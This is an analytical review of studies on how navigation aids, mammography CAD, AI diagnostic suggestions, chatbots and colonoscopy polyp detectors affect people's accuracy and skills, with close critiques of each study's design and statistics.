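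In the study, the same people navigated both with and without directions, and instructions to press a button stood in for a navigation device. The Washington Post's *Ditch the GPS. It's ruining your brain* instead describes a comparison between people "guided by directions" and participants who navigated "without the device". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to how receiving navigation directions impacts on the brain*, the neuroscientist Dean Burnett objected to the claim that satnavs "switch off" parts of the brain. The hippocampus is always active, and guidance only prevents the extra activity that difficult navigation would cause.

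Lower brain activity during guidance means that people aren't doing work the guidance has made unnecessary. Leg muscles are also less active in a lift, but we can't infer from that whether the passenger can still climb stairs. To detect a loss of ability, Javadi and colleagues would have had to test people's unaided navigation before and after a long period of guidance, but they were studying a different question. When their participants navigated for themselves, they chose the correct turn about 80% of the time.

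Burnett describes studies in which London taxi drivers had larger hippocampi than other people, while bus drivers, who follow fixed routes, were closer to normal. This suggests that years of demanding navigation can enlarge the hippocampus, but not that drivers who use GPS lose their ordinary navigation skills. Fajnerová and colleagues found slightly weaker connections between the hippocampus and some other brain regions after people had used the smart glasses for three months. But they made more than 120 comparisons, and none of the changes was significant after a strict correction for that number.

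### Displays that leave some navigation to the user

If guided people learn little because they have nothing to work out, a display that leaves them some decisions should help them learn more. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, Ishikawa and Takahashi (2013) compared a tool that showed the route with a paper map that did not. Users of the tool only followed the route and were worse at recognising scenes from the journey. Münzer's experiment suggests that this kind of learning has a drawback, since the people with a map or a compass learned more about the layout but also made more wrong turns.

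Letting people choose their own route may not be enough to help them remember their surroundings. Dahmani and Bohbot describe a 2013 experiment by Gardony and colleagues with an aid that gave the distance and direction of the destination but no turns. Users still remembered the environment less well, apparently because the aid divided their attention. Dahmani and Bohbot think turn-by-turn guidance harms memory mainly by disengaging people from their surroundings. Both explanations could be right, and a good display would then have to leave people decisions to make without keeping their eyes on the screen.

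Dahmani and Bohbot also suggest including landmarks in the instructions. *Lost or lasting?* (2025) tested people two years after a single walk with a mobile map that displayed landmarks, either as abstract symbols or as realistic 3D images. People had forgotten a good deal but still did better than chance on several tests. The style of the landmarks made no difference to how much they forgot. Since both maps had landmarks, comparing them can't show whether landmarks helped. It is also unknown whether using any of these displays for months would preserve people's ability to learn a new place unaided.

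Landmarks on a screen would not replace every kind of local knowledge. Inuit travellers in northern Canada traditionally navigate by the wind, the patterns of snowdrifts and the stars. Dahmani and Bohbot point out that the most direct GPS route there is rarely the best one, because GPS does not account for safety. They add that relying too heavily on the device can be life-threatening if it breaks down.

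## Radiologists and physicians who see a computer's opinion

Radiologists have used decision aids for decades, and they have the evidence in front of them the whole time, whereas drivers with a navigation app may never look at a map. US regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, in 1998. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

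### Marks on a mammogram

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a mammogram and marks areas that might be cancer. The radiologist looks at each marked area and decides whether the woman should come back for more tests. The marks are meant to catch cancers that the radiologist would otherwise overlook. Older systems did not classify the areas they marked.

Most of the marks that computer-aided detection (CAD) places on mammograms are false alarms. The most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues could find was that CAD would reveal one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened. It would also place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for the radiologist to dismiss.

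Researchers judge readers by their sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom they recall, and their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall. If 1,000 women are screened and five have cancer, a reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity recalls four of those five and about 100 women without cancer.

Radiologists can detect more cancers just by recalling more women, so a gain in sensitivity means little without the recall rate for healthy women. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, tested 19 radiologists on cases that included 31 cancers, all found after a screening that seemed normal. With CAD, the radiologists detected cancer in 42.1% of their readings of these 31 cases, up from 32.2% without it. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%.

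Reading order may matter too. Researchers usually told CAD users to study the films before looking at the marks. This way, the marks can only add to what readers have found, and readers still practise searching. Newer systems can also display their findings from the start, which may influence where readers look. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists two other arrangements, in which AI replaces one of two readers or sorts the mammograms by risk before anyone sees them.

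Looking at an image before seeing the software's marks is a safeguard only if people look as carefully as they would without the software. Some early studies asked radiologists for a verdict before they saw the marks and another immediately afterwards. This design can't detect whether radiologists search less thoroughly because they expect the marks, since that would already affect the first verdict.

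### Results in ordinary clinics

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in everyday use. They analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 US centres between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres adopted CAD during that period, and their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to the journal summary service NEJM Clinician, or about 30 more healthy women recalled for every 1,000 screened. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

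Lehman and colleagues addressed two possible objections to these results, that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD and that most mammograms at the time were on film. They studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

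Radiologists who used CAD may have differed from those who didn't, so Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. Lehman and colleagues advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The difference also depends on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall rate of about five per 1,000, so a gap of 6.3 percentage points is about 15 women. Many of these radiologists worked at one site with CAD and another without, so the patients may have differed as well.

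These figures are also weak evidence that heavy use of CAD did not badly damage radiologists' ability to read alone, which Lehman and colleagues did not set out to measure. The 107 radiologists used CAD for a median of 93% of their mammograms, yet their sensitivity without it was no lower than the 87.3% for all unaided readings. The evidence is weak because some of their unaided readings may date from before they adopted CAD.

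### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Taylor and colleagues ran a British trial of CAD in which 50 professionals each read 180 cases with and without the software. They found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity. An aid that finds some cancers but draws attention away from others could have no effect on average, and two studies built on the trial to look for this pattern.

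The software in that trial had missed few cancers, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and on 20 of these CAD had marked either nothing or only the wrong places. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with CAD and recalled 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison, but this result was so low that they recruited 19 other readers to read the same films without CAD. These readers recalled 68%. The table gives the share of decisions that were correct.

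| Type of case | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, with marks | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, no marks | 88% | 94% |

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Alberdi and colleagues consulted six experienced readers and removed six such cases. The gap narrowed, but the difference between 61% with CAD and 73% without was still statistically significant.

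The researchers suspected that readers took an unmarked film as reassurance. In the earlier trial, the unmarked films in each set of 60 cases had come from between six and 11 healthy women but only one or two women with cancer. Readers therefore had good reason to think an unmarked film was normal. They may have stopped searching too soon, or they may have noticed something suspicious and then dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. In the second case they were using CAD to decide whether a finding was abnormal, which its designers never intended.

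Another possible explanation is that the readers with CAD were more reluctant to recall anyone. Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women with correctly marked cancers. The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers, as the reassurance theory predicts, but a general reluctance would also change a recall rate near 50% more than one near 90%. The experiment gives good reason to suspect that missing marks misled readers, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often.

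Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, returned to the original trial and asked whether CAD had helped some readers and harmed others. They scored each reader's ability without CAD as

sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which is 0 for someone who can't tell cancers from healthy cases and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

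CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less able readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. It lowered the sensitivity of the six ablest readers by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers. The software was little help with these hard cancers because it correctly marked only four of them. The ablest readers' sensitivity also had more room to fall, since they had caught 40% of the hard cancers unaided, compared with 29% for the others.

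The drop among the most able readers was about 13 decisions out of 89. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing where CAD seemed to help and harm, which makes a contrast easier to find. They also selected the most able readers by their scores without CAD. Some of those readers will have been lucky, and their scores would tend to fall in the other session with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because readers' ability scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity, but it is hard to rule out with six people. Their argument that an average of zero can hide opposite effects is sound either way.

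### Wrong suggestions and experience

Newer software can suggest a diagnosis or a grade of suspicion, so it can be wrong in a more persuasive way than by leaving a film blank. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms, which runs from negative to highly suspicious. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists put in the correct category:

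| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table only compares readings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, and nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists presumably reached 79.7% partly by following correct suggestions that they could not have worked out for themselves, so the drop to 19.8% overstates how much worse they did than they would have done alone. A system that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases is also unreliable, and radiologists who used it for months would probably notice.

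*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compared how nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. The AI wrongly reported an aneurysm on some healthy scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings on their own but in only seven of 30 with the AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. There were few readers at each level, so the lack of change among the most experienced may be partly luck.

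Experience protected people in both studies, whereas Povyakalo and colleagues found the greatest harm among the most skilled readers. These results are compatible because the software can err in two ways. When it marks a harmless spot, the reader can examine that spot, and experts are good at recognising that it is harmless. When it fails to mark a cancer, the reader has no mark to examine, and only someone who would have found the cancer alone can miss it by relying on the software.

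*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues became less accurate when they had advice from a systematically biased AI. Pictures explaining the AI's output, which might have helped them reject bad suggestions, did not fix this.

### Weighing a probability against one's own view

Radiologists can also go wrong by giving an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which professional radiologists examined chest X-rays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) gives the number of radiologists as 227. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. On average, the contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not.

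Bayes' rule describes how someone should combine the two opinions. If the radiologist has already formed a view of the odds of disease, then

new odds = old odds × P(AI output | disease, own evidence) / P(AI output | no disease, own evidence).

The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the AI's output is if the patient has the disease than if the patient doesn't, given everything the radiologist has already seen. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information.

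A radiologist who treats an AI's score as independent evidence can count the same finding twice. In an example with invented numbers, a radiologist notices a faint shadow and thinks disease is as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The AI then gives a score that is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. If the AI's evidence were independent, the odds would become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But the AI may be reacting to the same shadow. Among patients with such a shadow, the score might be only twice as common in the sick as in the healthy, which would make the odds 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

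In this example, giving the AI too little weight would reduce the error. But the two mistakes won't generally cancel out, and the radiologists as a group gained nothing from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. RSNA (2025) reports that one of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for a similar division of labour in a 2025 editorial. This would stop the AI from swaying radiologists on the cases they read, but it would leave them with no practice on the kinds of case that went to the AI.

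### Screening trials with modern AI

Modern AI has done much better than the old CAD systems when hospitals used it to reorganise screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard European screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI at the time as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

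The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*).

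The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due. A high rate suggests that screening is missing cancers or that tumours are growing quickly between visits. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the main results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
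|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and took 44% less reading. Sensitivity rose without a loss of specificity, unlike in the 2003 test of CAD. AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut in interval cancers overstates the result. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, and it met that criterion.

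The trial measured the assisted performance of a whole screening programme by its outcomes for women. It did not measure how well the radiologists could read a mammogram once the AI was turned off. It also randomised women, not radiologists, so any radiologist who read for both groups could have carried habits from one to the other, the problem that Wang and Baiocchi described.

The programme might change readers' skill in several ways that nobody has measured. For the same number of women, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, so they would get less practice unless they took on more patients. They also knew that a mammogram with a score of 10 was more likely to show cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that such sorting may unconsciously change how readily radiologists recall a woman. But an AI that points out cancers radiologists would have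 missed could teach them what to look for.

### Physicians with a chatbot

Language models cover more of a doctor's work because they can suggest a diagnosis, justify it and recommend the next test. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered questions with 70.8% accuracy on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time.

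Citations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct. When physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they were more likely to adopt a correct answer (77%, compared with 34% without support) and much less likely to resist a wrong one (35%, compared with 92%). Since the physicians judged the sources themselves, some may have been more lenient with sources for answers they already believed. Still, the figures suggest that adding references is unlikely to help doctors tell good advice from bad.

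Training physicians in AI may not stop its errors from affecting their diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed about 20 hours of instruction in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

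If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The training did not fully protect these physicians from the model's errors. It may still have helped, but Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison. They also had no group working without the model, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians do worse with an assistant that is wrong on half the cases than with none. Training reduced commission errors in NASA's crew study without eliminating them, and something similar could be true here.

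### Who should go first

Another common proposal is to have the doctor answer before the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a collaborator. In one group, physicians saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. In the other, they wrote down their diagnoses, gave them to the AI and then decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the AI could also show where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

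| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups scored significantly higher with the AI than physicians did without it. The three-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient.

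*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, used the same cases with an ordinary version of GPT-4 and found no significant benefit. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their trial to its collaborative design. That is plausible, but their physicians were also more used to chatbots. In their trial, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

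Seeing the AI's answer first is likely to look good in a trial where the AI alone outscores the doctors, because following it is usually right. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so they couldn't test whether committing to an answer first protects physicians from bad advice. Even so, in the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physician consulted the AI, though they rose in 52.

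The AI had trouble giving an independent second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The model was instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but apparently followed those answers anyway. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation counts the same evidence twice, as Agarwal's radiologists did. Hospitals could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and showing its result only after the physician has answered.

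Whether physicians answer before or after seeing the AI's opinion may affect their skill more than their scores, because those who answer first practise making a diagnosis every time. A one-hour session can't show whether this makes a difference after a year. The unaided score of 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who knew they would then see the AI's opinion, so it may be lower than they would have scored with no AI to fall back on.

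### The same tool in different departments

Hospital staff work out among themselves who sees the computer's opinion and when, whereas in experiments the researchers decide. The sociologist Stephen Barley watched staff do this when two Massachusetts hospitals bought identical CT scanners, which build images of the inside of the body from many X-rays. He described the results in *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986).

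At one hospital, the technologists who ran the scanner knew more about CT than several of the radiologists, and ended up explaining images to doctors who ranked above them. This embarrassed both groups, and the radiologists began to avoid the scanner, so the technologists made more of the routine decisions. At the other hospital, the radiologists knew more and gave the orders, and the technologists came to depend on them. Barley's comparison suggests that who gets to practise with a new machine depends partly on who understands it when it arrives, though the scanner was not a decision aid.

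Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina found similar variety in how radiologists used AI in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). They observed three groups of radiologists in a US hospital. One group used AI tools to look for breast cancer, another to look for lung cancer, and the third to estimate children's ages from their bones. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' judgements and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only the lung radiologists regularly used the results. They had developed ways of questioning them, working out what might have led to a result and comparing that with their own reasoning. The other two groups did not do this, and the AI's results had little influence on their final judgements.

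The lung radiologists used their judgement on every disagreement, while their colleagues' decision aid barely affected their decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, which examined real diagnoses of blood clots in the lung, also found lasting differences in how radiologists responded to the AI, and a pattern of agreement that changed over time.

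## Endoscopists after the polyp detector is switched off

Few studies retested radiologists without the software. In colonoscopy, researchers in several countries have compared doctors' unassisted results before and after AI was introduced, and their findings conflict.

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling the tube back out. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one.

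Patients of endoscopists with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. According to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%, and a single colonoscopy misses about a quarter of adenomas. Clinics can calculate the rate from ordinary records, but it depends on the patients as well as the endoscopist, so it can fall simply because fewer patients have adenomas. It also counts a colonoscopy that finds one adenoma the same as one that finds five.

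A polyp detector is AI software that analyses the camera's picture during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining. The endoscopist decides whether the box contains anything worth removing.

### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) started the argument. It used records from four Polish centres that had joined a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. The centres installed a polyp detector in late 2021. After that, the detector turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, both for the trial's patients and for everyone else.

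Budzyń and colleagues studied patients who had colonoscopies because of symptoms or for follow-up, not for screening. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the detector arrived. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

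Before the detector was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres had any AI. Nobody took the AI away afterwards. The endoscopists were still using it on other days of the same months, and on those days they found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies, or 25.3%. Fortune (2025) reported a lower rate "after having said tools taken away", which encourages readers to mistake 28.4% for the rate with AI.

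These figures fill three of the four cells needed for Wang and Baiocchi's effects:

| | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 28.4% | no data |
| After they had used it for a while | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Adopting AI seems to have done harm compared with the period before it. The global effect is 25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 points, and the skilling effect is 22.4 − 28.4 = −6.0 points. An ordinary trial would compare only the two figures in the bottom row and find a gain of 2.9 points from AI, which is the global effect minus the skilling effect, −3.1 − (−6.0). On this reading, the trial would show a gain only because the AI's users had become so much worse without it.

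The empty cell is the detection rate of endoscopists using AI for the first time. The 100 procedures that Budzyń and colleagues left out at each centre might have given a rough estimate of it. Without it, we can't estimate the immediate effect or the habituation effect, so we can't tell whether the AI helped these endoscopists at first and then stopped helping, or never helped them. The bottom row only approximates "always had the aid", since the AI was on for about half of the procedures in that period.

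Only the 6.0-point fall is statistically significant. A simple test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the 2.9-point gain in the trial-style comparison, and Budzyń and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI-assisted procedures and those done before AI was introduced.

The two negative effects depend on the strong assumption that the endoscopists would have kept finding adenomas in 28.4% of patients if the AI had never been introduced. If something else that winter would have lowered their rate to 25.4% anyway, the skilling effect would be −3.0 points and the global effect about zero. If the rate would have fallen to 22.4%, there would be no deskilling, and the AI would bring a gain of 2.9 points. The trial-style comparison doesn't have this problem, because both of its figures come from the same months.

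### What else changed that winter

The two groups of patients differed somewhat. Men made up 38.0% of the first group and 45.4% of the second, and more of the second group had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that both changes should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall more striking. They are right about men, who had more adenomas. But sedation made almost no difference in their data (the detection rate was 25.9% with it and 25.1% without), and the second group was also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. The endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones.

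After adjustment for sex and age (over or under 60), the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. The recorded differences between patients therefore don't explain the fall, but unrecorded ones might. The reason for the examination, for example, was missing in more than a third of cases.

A bigger disruption came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and eligible procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients from further down the lists may have had less urgent complaints and fewer adenomas. Endoscopists may also have worked faster to clear a long list, but the diagnostic patients partly replaced screening patients, so we don't know whether anyone was busier overall.

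Data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, would help to settle this. A drop would suggest hurry or less careful searching, but Budzyń and colleagues had no such data. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations, since one period was mostly autumn and the other mostly winter.

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), but at about a fifth it was similar to the relative drop in the detection rate, so it doesn't contradict the main result. Detection of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer, did not fall (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). The endoscopists found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. If they missed more adenomas in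 the second period, the additional ones seem to have been mainly less dangerous, but the counts of serious lesions are too small to be sure.

The fall was also very uneven. These are the unassisted rates at each centre, the later ones worked out from the paper's totals:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

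Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the other centres' rates had less room to fall, but they also mention regression to the mean, since a high first rate may have been partly luck, as with the best mammogram readers. This could explain why the rate fell further at Centre 3 than at Centre 2, but it could explain the fall in the average of all four only if autumn 2021 was an unusually good period for the whole group. Rates from earlier years would show whether it was.

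A similar pattern appears among the endoscopists. The five women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that was not statistically significant. The women did about a quarter of the later procedures but accounted for roughly two thirds of the fall. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and Budzyń and colleagues advise caution about all such subgroups. Much of the result may instead depend on a few endoscopists who had been finding many adenomas and then found an ordinary number.

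A comment published with the study, which Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes, called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori were more cautious in replying to letters about the study. They described it as generating a hypothesis and said the field needed clinical studies to determine whether the effect was real.

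### Where endoscopists look

Three months is a short time for an endoscopist with 27 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, so the effect, if genuine, may have another explanation. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and that overreliance was probably part of the cause. The paper suggests that people who get used to support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would lower unassisted performance more through reduced effort than through lost knowledge.

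The most relevant evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Troya and colleagues tracked endoscopists' eye movements. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in one of the letters, report that when AI was on, the endoscopists' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance over the image and they more often mistook normal lining for polyps. They infer that endoscopists wait for the software's boxes instead of searching systematically.

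This fits the theory, but the shorter eye movements occurred while the AI was on. An endoscopist who searches more narrowly with the detector on might resume their usual search as soon as it is off, which would mean no deskilling. To explain the Polish result, the narrower search would have to carry over into days without AI, and nobody tracked the Polish endoscopists' eyes on those days. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. But the Polish endoscopists could see whether the detector was on, so they weren't expecting its support when it was off.

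Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. They distinguish automation bias from a slower change they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. With software checking every frame, an endoscopist might concentrate on exposing the whole lining, including the folds where polyps are hard to see, and on deciding what to do about the polyps they find. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend regular sessions with the AI off and separate audits of results with and without it.

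The Polish figures give little support to the idea that endoscopists' attention moved to something more valuable. If it had, detection should have improved on days with AI, when the software covered the part they had given up. But detection on those days was no better than before the AI arrived, and probably a little worse. The idea could still be partly right, because a detection rate doesn't measure whether treatment decisions improved.

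It is also unclear whether endoscopists this experienced rely on AI much. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about how much of the searching they left to a polyp detector. None relied on it alone, but those early in their careers relied on it most and often responded to every box it drew. Those in mid-career did their own search and used the software to catch polyps they might have missed. Most late-career endoscopists stopped using it because they found the boxes distracting and doubted that it found anything important. Some tried it again every few months and were disappointed each time.

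False alarms were a large part of the complaint. Barkun and colleagues cite a count of 26 or 27 per colonoscopy, most of them brief. Veterans who find the software so annoying seem unlikely to become dependent on it within three months. If the Polish endoscopists felt the same, distraction might explain why they did no better with AI than before, but it wouldn't explain why they did worse on days when the AI was off. Barkun and colleagues acknowledge that thirteen interviews are only a basis for guesses, and the interviews didn't measure anyone's skill.

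### Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre put polyp detectors in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 procedures with AI and 2,356 without. There were 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

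Unassisted detection did not decline. Endoscopists whose detection rate was at least 25% before the AI was introduced kept improving in the rooms without it, while those who started below 25% stayed about the same. The researchers measured this with a cumulative sum chart, a running total that moves up or down with each procedure depending on whether the endoscopist found an adenoma. A lasting change in detection changes the slope of the chart.

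The study covers a much longer period than the Polish one, but it has no group of endoscopists who never had AI. People may improve for many reasons over three years, and a larger gain from experience could hide a small loss from using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. The editorial also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It wrongly says that the fall in the Polish study occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, when everyone in that study was highly experienced.

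Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying pattern in the Japanese data, where the group without AI had significantly more large adenomas, more adenomas with severe abnormalities and more invasive cancers. They suggest that the AI draws endoscopists' attention to trivial growths, so that they miss dangerous ones. If so, the AI harms endoscopists' performance while they are using it, and a study designed only to measure deskilling would not detect this.

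In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers report 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and the researchers argue that endoscopists hardly need software to find growths of this size, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for. This explanation seems more likely, since an endoscopist would have to be badly distracted to overlook a 2 cm cancer.

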